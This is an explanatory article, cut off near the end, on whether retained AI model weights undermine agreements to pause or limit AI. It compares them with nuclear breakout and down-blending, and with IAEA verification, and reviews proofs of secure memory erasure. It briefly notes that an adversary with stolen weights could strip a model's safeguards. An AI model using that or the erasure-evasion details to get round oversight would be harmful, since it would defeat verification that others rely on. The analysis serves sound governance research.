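# Stored AI model weights and the fragility of agreements to hold back AI

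## Stored models, latency and breakout time

Agreements to hold back artificial intelligence (AI) are promises by states or companies not to build, use or modify certain AI systems. Such agreements between rival states are so far only proposals. In one proposal, Plan A by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would meanwhile count chips and audit data centres.

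A trained AI model is a file, so a party that agrees to stop using one can still keep a copy. No known method proves that every copy has been deleted. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can watch a state dilute its weapons-grade uranium until it can no longer be used in a bomb. Whether this difference makes restraint on AI more fragile than nuclear restraint depends on separate claims about files, chips, inspectors and governments.

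### What weights are, and why copying them is cheap

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with a small amount of code, they make up the trained model. During training, the developer feeds very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes these numbers step by step to improve the outputs. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the model develops its foundational capabilities in this stage.

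Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of data, and it changes the model's weights. Inference is using the weights to compute outputs, such as answers to questions, without changing them. Training and inference can run on the same chips, which will matter for inspectors who want to know what a data centre is doing.

Training a frontier model takes far more resources than storing or running it. Models whose developers keep the weights private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), but the trained model can run on a single cluster of a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one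 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces copies, because developers run many instances of the model on different hardware and save checkpoints along the way.

Nearly all of the expense of a model lies in training, which produces the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI threats, quotes Nevo and colleagues' judgement that in some cases, though not all, someone who acquires the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. That person could be someone other than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

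The cost of running a model limits what someone can do with a copy of its weights, and newer models often do more computation for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which training stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computation used to run models grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as its owner would then pay far more for inference than the training had cost. Even outside this scenario, a state needs little hardware to secretly run a few copies of a banned model, but a great deal to run millions at once.

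### Latency and breakout in nuclear policy

Nuclear policy has long dealt with capabilities that a state lacks today but could soon have. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, which he called the latency question. The research project *Nuclear Weapons Latency* accordingly defines latency as a length of time, and takes into account a state's motives and willingness to spend as well as its technology.

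Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, use "latency" differently, to mean having a working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. By their count, ten states have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 have at some time had latency in this sense. Both meanings are still used in the literature. More generally, a latent capability is one that is not in use but that its holder can make usable from what it already has.

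States have reasons to stop at that point. A report of a Wilson Center workshop describes latency as a hedge that keeps the option of a weapon open and may spare the state the isolation, sanctions or military attack that an open weapons programme would bring. Participants could not agree on whether corporations can have latent capability. This is less doubtful for AI, because companies train many of the leading models and store the weights.

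A state breaks out when it uses the option. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes this as reaching a weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. A state is usually considered to have reached that point when it has enough fissile material for one device. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, defines breakout time for uranium as the time a country needs to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to set this time at one year. For any agreement, breakout time is the time between deciding to break it and having the forbidden capability.

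The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a narrower measure called conversion time. Its glossary defines this as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb (IAEA, 2022). The estimate assumes that the state already has all the facilities it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts. It excludes transport and final assembly. Conversion time depends on the material's initial form. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compared these estimates with the agency's goals for detecting a diversion.

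| Starting material | Conversion time (IAEA) | Detection goal in 2005 (Cochran) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimate for metal has some historical support. Cochran calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The detection goals are harder to defend. For metal, the goal was at least three times the conversion time, so a state could finish its components before the IAEA expected to notice anything. The IAEA could relax the goals for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material. Still, the table shows how a nuclear agreement can lengthen a state's breakout time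 from days to months if the state turns its metal into low enriched uranium.

The word latency has recently entered AI policy with a different emphasis. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, argue that Europe needs "AI latency", meaning the people, data, computing power and institutions to build a good enough model quickly if a crisis cuts off access to American or Chinese ones. Their nuclear example is Japan, which has a large civilian industry and stocks of separated plutonium but no weapons. As an example of the skills involved, they cite SEA-LION, a state-backed programme in Singapore that further trains openly published models such as LLaMA and Qwen.

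An industrial base of this kind resembles an enrichment plant, because it can produce a capability after some months of visible work. Retained weights, meaning a copy of a trained model that its holder keeps but does not use, are much closer to a finished product in storage. A country can have either without the other. For example, a small state with a stolen copy of a model's weights and a rack of chips has retained weights but almost no industrial base.

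### The argument that stored weights make agreements fragile

The case for fragility rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can confirm that a party has deleted every copy of a model.
2. A party that kept a copy can have the model in use again within days.
3. Inspectors need longer than that to notice, and governments need longer still to agree on an answer.
4. An agreement can therefore fail before anyone responds to the violation.

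Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier AI development, makes the fullest case that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. He points out that ordinary training creates copies of the weights, and that the developer could also extract them from supposedly secure hardware much more easily than an outside attacker could. Even honest deletion would not help, because the other side could not tell whether it was real. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because they would otherwise have to monitor every cluster large enough to run one.

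A holder could plausibly restart a stored model within days, because inference needs so few chips. The actual restart time, meaning the time it takes to bring the model back into use, depends on the model's size and the hardware at hand.

The claim that inspectors and governments are slow is based on nuclear experience. Cochran thought the IAEA's one-month goal for unirradiated material was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He believed the agency's staff would not even have time to write a report to its governing board and the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Any such figure for AI is still a guess, because no treaty inspectorate exists to provide one.

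Each premise could be wrong independently of the others. If a restart took a year, hidden copies would matter much less. If monitors could detect a forbidden model within hours of its first use, and governments had already decided how to respond, they might have enough time to act even if a restart took only days.

### The timing condition

All of this comes down to a comparison of times. An agreement gives protection when

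**detection time + response time < breakout time**

with detection time and breakout time running from the same moment. Response time includes more than the final action. A US assessment of verification under START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arms, separated the collection of information from the judgement of whether the cheating mattered and from the countermeasures themselves. Each takes time.

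Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, who cites that assessment, gives the condition a formal version for a pause in AI development. Two countries stop advancing, one of them ahead, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader can restart with its lead intact if

min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < *T*

where *D* is the delay before detection, *ℓ* the delay in carrying out a response, *R* the time left until the pause ends anyway, and *T* the time the follower needs to catch up. If the pause is due to end soon, *R* is the smaller number and detection hardly matters. Otherwise this is the timing condition, with catch-up time as the breakout time.

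In Gan's model, *T* shrinks even while both sides comply. Installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, and the model assumes it doubles every six months, so a cheat who starts later advances faster. Catch-up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader takes ten months to find out, the follower has already overtaken it, even though detection within a year might have looked adequate at signing. The figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate any real country's position. Some of them come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's calculation of how long cooperation can last also sets the response delay to zero, which makes the defender's position look better than it would be.

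Protection is also a stricter standard than deterrence. A government may decide against cheating because the risk of getting caught in time is high enough. With Gan's illustrative payoffs and a 12-month window for response, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring needed for deterrence is inversely proportional to the length of the window. By the same formula, a one-week window would require roughly thirty times as much monitoring as either country in the example would be willing to pay for. Gan's follower has to do research to catch up, whereas the holder of a stored model already has the result, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the model could be restarted within days.

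### Three kinds of restraint

"Holding back AI" can mean not training stronger models, not deploying an existing model, or not fine-tuning or extending one. Real measures combine these. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The company will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones, which restricts one use of an existing model in order to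 slow the next. Anthropic chose these measures itself and can extend or drop them. It is also building computing systems that protect weights better against theft, which suggests that it means to keep the weights.

A limit on training leaves existing models legal. In the regime Barnett describes, states ban training runs above a set amount of computation and restrict research that would undermine the ban. They keep running the models they have, on the assumption that none of these is catastrophically dangerous. The breakout time is the time needed for a new training run and the research behind it, on a large number of chips. Stored weights could shorten it indirectly, since a model good enough to automate AI research could speed up work on its successor through inference alone.

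If an agreement limits deployment, the stored file contains the whole forbidden capability. Breakout time shrinks to the time needed to restart the model, and the claim that nobody can confirm deletion directly affects whether the agreement can work. Inspectors also have to search small clusters as well as the large ones that training requires.

A limit on fine-tuning or extension is violated by changing the weights. The holder can keep the model and may be allowed to run it, so possession doesn't show whether the holder has complied. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes direct harm, or into one that helps to build such a system. The breakout time here is how long the modification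 takes, and inspectors would have to tell an altered model from the permitted one.

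## What the nuclear record shows about removing a capability

Governments have taken weapons material out of use many times, often with foreign inspectors watching. The best-documented method is down-blending, which means mixing highly enriched uranium with low-enriched uranium until the mixture is unusable in weapons. A bomb needs a high concentration of the isotope uranium-235. The uranium-238 that dilutes it is chemically identical, so no chemical process can undo the mixing. A state that wants its weapons-grade material back has to run the mixture through an enrichment plant.

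### How down-blending works

Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, and the quantities follow from this. Suppose an operator has one tonne of uranium at 90 per cent uranium-235 and dilutes it with *B* tonnes of blendstock at 1.5 per cent. The product should come out at 4.4 per cent, which suits power reactors. Then

0.90 + 0.015*B* = 0.044 × (1 + *B*)

and *B* is about 29.5. The operator ends up with 30.5 tonnes of low enriched uranium. It contains about 1.34 tonnes of uranium-235, more than the original 0.9 tonnes, because the blendstock brings some of its own. The largest programme of this kind had the same proportions. According to Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, Russia's yearly target was to dilute 30 tonnes of highly enriched uranium with 885 tonnes of blendstock, which makes 915 tonnes of fuel.

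Russia diluted the weapons uranium with depleted uranium left over from the Cold War, which it first enriched to 1.5 per cent uranium-235. Natural uranium, at 0.7 per cent, would have been simpler to use, but Timbie, an adviser at the US State Department, explains that the fuel would then have contained too much uranium-234, which is highly radioactive, and uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons. The enrichment used about 4 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes) a year, to make fuel containing about 5.5 million. Timbie concluded that the process made economic sense only as a way of getting rid of weapons material.

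The uranium arrived as solid weapon parts, and the plants had to turn it into a gas before they could mix it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013), technicians machined the parts into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, converted the oxide into uranium hexafluoride gas, and mixed it with gaseous blendstock.

American monitors mainly measured enrichment and flow. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 kiloelectronvolts, and in a large, uniform sample the emission rate is proportional to enrichment. With a portable detector, monitors could therefore confirm, without opening a sealed container, that it held weapons-grade uranium. They took between 2,500 and 3,000 of these measurements a year. At the mixing point, instruments on the outside of the pipes exposed the gas to neutrons and gamma rays and recorded its response. According to Timbie,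 this let the monitors continuously determine the enrichment and mass flow of both inputs and the product.

According to *Highly Enriched Uranium Disposition*, a web page of the US nuclear security agency (NNSA), nobody can use highly enriched uranium for weapons once a plant has down-blended it. This is true of the mixture as it stands, and may be permanently true for a state without enrichment plants, but other states could enrich the uranium again. According to WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending*, making one tonne at 93 per cent from natural uranium takes about 200,000 separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, recovering one tonne at 90 per cent from the 30.5 tonnes of down-blended fuel takes only about 36,000 SWU, if the plant discards its waste at 1.5 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, which the fuel has already been through.

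How long this takes depends on the plant. When Timbie wrote, the United States was planning a modern plant with a capacity of 3.5 million SWU a year. It could do the work for that tonne in about four days, once its operators had rearranged the centrifuges for high enrichment. A state with 5,000 early-model centrifuges, each producing roughly one SWU a year, would need about seven years for the tonne, but would have enough for a first bomb after about ten weeks. Down-blending therefore gains much less time against a large nuclear power than against a state with a small enrichment industry.

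### The purchase of 500 tonnes of Russian uranium

In the US-Russian programme, the diluted uranium also left Russia. The two governments agreed in February 1993 that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States. Deliveries began in 1995, and the final shipment arrived in December 2013 (World Nuclear News, *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*, 2013). Lawrence Livermore equates the 500 tonnes with about 20,000 warheads. At Timbie's ratio, the uranium became roughly 15,000 tonnes of fuel, which for years supplied about a tenth of American electricity. The United States also declared 174 tonnes of its own highly enriched uranium surplus, according to the IAEA (2005).

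The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, distinguishes two aims in such work. Transparency gives confidence that a declared activity is taking place, and irreversibility gives confidence that the material cannot return to weapons. Monitors in the Russian plants provided transparency, while irreversibility came largely from shipping the fuel to the United States and burning it in reactors there, because Russia could then no longer re-enrich it.

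Monitoring started late and stayed incomplete for years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that about a third of the fuel delivered from 1995 to 1998 had left Russia before monitoring was in place at the plants concerned. The US government accepted this because it wanted the material out of Russia quickly. In October 1996, Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance payment. Even then, American monitors could visit most plants only six times a year, for up to five days, and had to give 30 working days' notice. One plant, in the Urals, let them keep a permanent office and visit daily.

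GAO also described limits to the monitoring. The flow meters had a design accuracy of plus or minus 20 per cent, and by 1999 only one of the three blending plants had them. No instrument could show whether the uranium came from a weapon. Monitors never entered the sites where Russia took warheads apart, and when GAO reported, they had not been able to watch technicians cut up the parts, because the shapes were secret. In 1997 they found one cylinder of fuel that did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the United States refused to accept it under the purchase. Coverage had improved by 2004, when two of the plants had continuous monitors and the third was due to get them, according to Timbie.

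Money kept the programme going, but financial problems interrupted it several times. Russia expected to earn about 12 billion dollars. It received about a third of the fuel's value in natural uranium, which American trade rules kept it from selling for years. Partly for this reason, Russia interrupted deliveries, and by the end of 1998 it was 9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium behind schedule. In 2000 it halted shipments again because it feared that a Swiss company with a claim against it would seize the payments. Both governments wanted the deal, but they had to intervene repeatedly to sustain it.

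The purchase also covered only about two fifths of Russia's highly enriched uranium, based on an estimate cited by GAO of 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994. Russia decided how much was surplus, and by the end of the programme it was resisting an extension. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn told The Moscow Times (2013) that Russia still had far more highly enriched uranium than its military programmes plausibly needed. Over twenty years, the United States gained good evidence about the uranium Russia sold but almost none about the rest.

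### Why plutonium is harder to remove

Plutonium has no practical equivalent of uranium-238. Almost any mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon. The IAEA makes an exception only for plutonium with at least 80 per cent of the isotope plutonium-238, which is far too scarce to dilute a weapons stockpile. An operator can mix plutonium with uranium or an inert material, but a chemist can separate it again. The IAEA's conversion times are therefore weeks for unirradiated plutonium mixtures and months for low enriched uranium.

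The main alternatives are to burn plutonium in reactors or to bury it. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, in which each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Both eventually chose to mix it with uranium to make reactor fuel. Burning the fuel in a reactor changes the plutonium's mix of isotopes and leaves the remaining plutonium inside spent fuel that is dangerous to handle, although a state with a reprocessing plant can still extract it.

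The agreement never reached its goal. The cost of the American fuel plant rose steeply, and the United States moved to a cheaper plan of diluting the plutonium with an inert material and burying it in New Mexico. Russia objected that dilution left the isotopes unchanged, so the United States could dig up the plutonium and reuse it. President Putin suspended the agreement in 2016, citing both this objection and unfriendly American actions, and Russia formally withdrew in October 2025. Politics had much to do with the failure, but the technical objection was sound, and there was no cheap way to dispose of the plutonium that both sides would have recognised as irreversible.

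### Declared stocks and the problem of completeness

Most nuclear inspection concerns material that a state keeps and uses. The IAEA sets the standard using significant quantities and timeliness goals. Significant quantities are its estimates of how much material a first weapon requires, which Baker (2023) sets out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Timeliness goals, which Cochran examined, are detection goals of one, three or twelve months.

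| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

By this accounting, a tonne of uranium at 90 per cent is 36 significant quantities, and the goal is to detect a diversion within one month. Down-blending reduces this to about 18 significant quantities and extends the goal to twelve months. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Some critics think a state could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the official quantities. If they are right, a theft smaller than the system is designed to detect would be enough.

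Nuclear inspections have a good record at declared sites. States report what nuclear material they hold. Inspectors count, weigh and sample it, and monitor it with seals and cameras between visits. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons. This may show that inspections deter diversion, or that states prefer to cheat elsewhere. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under these agreements, and the IAEA's safeguards did not reveal them.

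Governments strengthened nuclear inspections in the 1990s because Iraq's weapons programme had come close to producing a bomb. States that accept an Additional Protocol let inspectors ask for access to almost any location and take environmental samples there. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but it has rarely been tested, and the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. In its assessment for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

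Checking that a declared stock is complete is hardest when a state has already run a weapons programme. South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It finished six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. By then the government had destroyed many records of the weapons work, though the enrichment plant's operating records survived.

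Inspectors used those records to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared the result with what South Africa declared. The government cooperated closely and offered access to sites beyond those it had declared. The IAEA found no sign that anything was missing, but it warned that completeness is inherently difficult to verify in a country with a long nuclear history. For example, if a plant has made 500 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, an error of 5 per cent in the estimate of its past output is 25 kilograms, a whole significant quantity.

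The same kind of check exposed a false declaration in North Korea. Baker recounts that the IAEA's first inspections there showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors could catch the understatement because plutonium production leaves physical traces that they can compare with a government's account. Diplomacy then failed, and North Korea later left the treaty and built weapons.

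### Iran and the design of breakout time

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept its nuclear knowledge and part of its enrichment industry. The deal was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year, from the two to three months that American officials had estimated before it. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb.

The nuclear deal with Iran limited both its stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges. On the WISE Uranium Project's figures, producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade, enough for one bomb, takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium but about 1,000 from uranium already enriched to 4.4 per cent. Removing the low enriched stock can therefore multiply the work by about five. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low enriched material to Russia in December 2015 and agreed to keep no more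 than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent, which contains less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb. It also agreed to enrich with only about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. At roughly one SWU per centrifuge per year, these would take about a year to produce enough for a bomb from natural uranium.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This fits the estimate of as many as ten bombs that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, gave in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Enriching the uranium to weapons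 grade would take little further work. If Iran accepted a wasteful process in which a fifth of the discarded uranium was still uranium-235, about 60 SWU would be enough for one weapon, close to 1 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

The attacks also ended the inspectors' continuous record of the stock. Inspectors rely on earlier measurements, rather than remeasuring everything at each visit, as long as seals, cameras and frequent checks keep the record unbroken. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Before June 2025, its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. An agreement reached in Cairo that September restored some access to undamaged sites, but Iran declared it void in November, and a second war began in February 2026.

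In its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unaccounted for, and that the agency lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched stock more than a year ago. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The Iranian outlet Tabnak, which published the text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), points out that this does not prove a diversion either.

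The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Washington demands that Iran remove or dilute its whole stock, and Iran refuses to let any of it leave the country, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports.

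Diluting or removing the uranium by agreement before the war would have lengthened breakout time whether or not inspectors stayed. Monitoring uranium left in place protected other countries only while the monitoring continued. Even so, if inspectors return, they can weigh and sample what they find and compare it with the 2025 figure to work out how much, if any, they still need to look for.

### Knowledge that survives disarmament

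A state that gives up its nuclear material still has people who know how to turn such material into a weapon, and some strategists count this ability to rebuild as a deterrent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this ability can fade. Much of a designer's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working alongside others and cannot fully write it down. The American weapons designers they interviewed described long apprenticeships before a newcomer could make sound judgements. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain needed years of work to build their first bombs, although both had detailed information about the American design. If a whole generation neither designed nor tested weapons, a state might have to reinvent part of the technology.

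Something like this happened on a small scale in the United States. In the 2000s the nuclear weapons complex had to relearn how to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. It succeeded, after delays and at considerable cost. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that a second invention of nuclear weapons would probably be easier than the first, if only because everyone would know that the weapons work. Baker's account also limits their argument. He treats getting fissile material as the hardest step, and design and assembly as relatively simple, so a state that still had the material could probably recover much of the rest.

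The decay of tacit skill would affect someone who kept AI model weights less than it affects a former weapons state. Training a frontier model takes experienced people, and a company that stopped for a decade might struggle to do it again. But someone who has the finished weights needs only the skill to run the model.

### What carries over to AI

Baker's study draws lessons from nuclear arms control for one kind of AI rule, a limit on training with large numbers of specialised chips. He concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control dealt with. Developers might fear that inspectors would learn where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear power plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases. He roughly calculates that inspecting chips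 in data centres would cost no more than the nuclear inspections that states already accept. The IAEA spent about 150 million dollars on verification in 2022.

The preparations are substantial. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's data or software, and governments would have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew this way. For example, American and Soviet inspectors first checked intermediate-range missiles and only later the long-range ones that mattered more. Baker also warns that states will probably accept less intrusion for AI while they give its risks low priority.

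Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, are more doubtful about how far the comparison holds. They note that a cluster of chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector often only has to check whether a substance is present. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, and inspection rules would have to keep up. These problems make Baker's programme harder to carry out, but they do not undermine his case that inspectors can account for chips.

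His case does not extend to stored models. Chips can be accounted for in much the same way as uranium. Each chip is in one place, and moving it leaves a gap in the inventory, just as a state that diverts 25 kilograms of uranium has 25 kilograms less to show the IAEA. Inspectors can verify a declared quantity this way, but they have to judge from intelligence, access and old records whether the state has other stock or the means to make more. With model weights even the inventory check fails, because copying a file leaves the declared copy in place.

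## What can be proved about deletion

A company that says it has deleted a model may mean that a particular device, such as a server or disk, no longer holds the file. It may also mean that no copy exists anywhere. An inspector can verify the first claim under certain assumptions about the device. Nobody can verify the second for ordinary digital data, even if the company is honest and cooperates fully.

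Inspectors can prove that a file is not on a device if they can show that other data fills the device's entire capacity. The claim that no copy exists, however, covers every storage device in the world, including those the inspectors don't know about. If a company copied its weights to a portable drive last year, its servers will respond to any test exactly as they would if nobody had made a copy. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) conclude in *Proving Erasure* that a storage provider cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying classical (non-quantum) information is undetectable.

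Nuclear inspectors checking whether a declared stock is complete can at least estimate the most that a plant could have made. The number of copies of a file has no such limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. A court that orders a company to delete a model also has trouble confirming that no copies remain.

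### Filling a device's memory

Even on a single device, the usual ways of deleting a file are unreliable. Li and Ni (2023) explain in *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* that pressing delete typically removes only the link to the file and leaves its contents on the disk. Overwriting the contents makes recovery harder, but they think it cannot guarantee complete removal because physical traces may remain. For flash memory, which solid-state drives use, the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) considers this impractical because of the time and cost. A holder who can spare the hardware may do better to shred it in front of the inspectors.

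In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier makes the device fill its memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old, and then tests whether the new data is there. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the verifier sends a random sequence as long as the device's writable memory and asks for it back. Nobody can compress random data, so the device needs all its writable memory to store the sequence. If it used just 100 bits for something else, its chance of returning the sequence correctly would be at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

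The verifier can save time by asking for a random sample. An example in Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, shows how this works. A device has 100 kilobytes of memory, which the verifier treats as 3,200 blocks, and the device wants to hide a 6-kilobyte program. The program takes up 192 blocks, so the device can store only 3,008 blocks of the new data. It can therefore answer a question about a randomly chosen block 94 per cent of the time. If it keeps back a share *h* of its memory, its chance of answering *r* questions correctly is about

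(1 − *h*)ʳ

which for *h* = 0.06 and *r* = 112 is just under 0.1 per cent.

Hiding a smaller file is easier. By this formula, the verifier needs 66 questions to limit the risk to 0.1 per cent if the device keeps back a tenth of its memory, and 688 if it keeps back a hundredth. The proven bounds are slightly looser. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) used 71 questions for a tenth, and said that the hundreds needed for a hundredth would be inefficient on the small devices they studied.

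The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. With 6 extra kilobytes hidden, the device in the example could store both the new data and the program, and would pass every time. The device must also answer alone, or it could send the random data to another machine and retrieve the answers from there. The proof applies only to the moment of the test, so the owner could reload the file the next day from a copy kept elsewhere.

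### Replacing isolation with a time limit

Designers of these protocols used to assume that the device was isolated during the test, which in practice meant jamming its communications or putting it in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with a limit on how quickly outside help can arrive. The verifier times each answer and rejects any that arrives after a set deadline. If a helper is far enough away, the device cannot forward the question and get a reply in time.

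The proof assumes a strong attacker. The distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power, knows all the earlier questions, and can rewrite the device's entire memory before each new one, but it cannot act between a question and its answer. Since each question is random, the helper gains nothing from the earlier ones, and it can do no better than leave the device in the state that answers the most questions correctly. The chance of cheating successfully therefore still shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

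Sending as much random data as the device can hold is slow over a weak connection. In a second protocol, Bursuc and colleagues have the verifier send only a short seed, from which the device computes the data itself. The device fills each block with a label, computed by applying a hash function to the labels of several earlier blocks. (Nobody can predict the output of a hash function without computing it.) A device could cheat by discarding some labels and recomputing them on demand. To prevent this, the protocol arranges the dependencies so that restoring a missing label takes a long chain of calculations. If the device can compute at most *q* hashes within the time limit, and restoring a label takes at least *γ* of them, the protocol is secure as long as *q* < *γ*.

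### From small sensors to AI servers

Most tests of these protocols so far have used very small devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven of the protocols on three microcontrollers, connected by Bluetooth to a laptop a metre away. With the fastest hash function for each device, erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes and proving it took between 1.3 and 31 seconds. No protocol was best in all cases, and one of the fastest guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The experiments measured speed on a fixed part of the memory and included no attempts to cheat. Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from data destruction, which has to withstand forensic recovery by someone who has the device.

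The main evidence for AI hardware comes from *Memory Wipes*, in which samdorey reports a series of tests by the engineering group Amodo Design. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the group wiped an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured Bursuc and colleagues' method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, with a one-millisecond time limit. The server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the group chose a dependency chain of 65,536.

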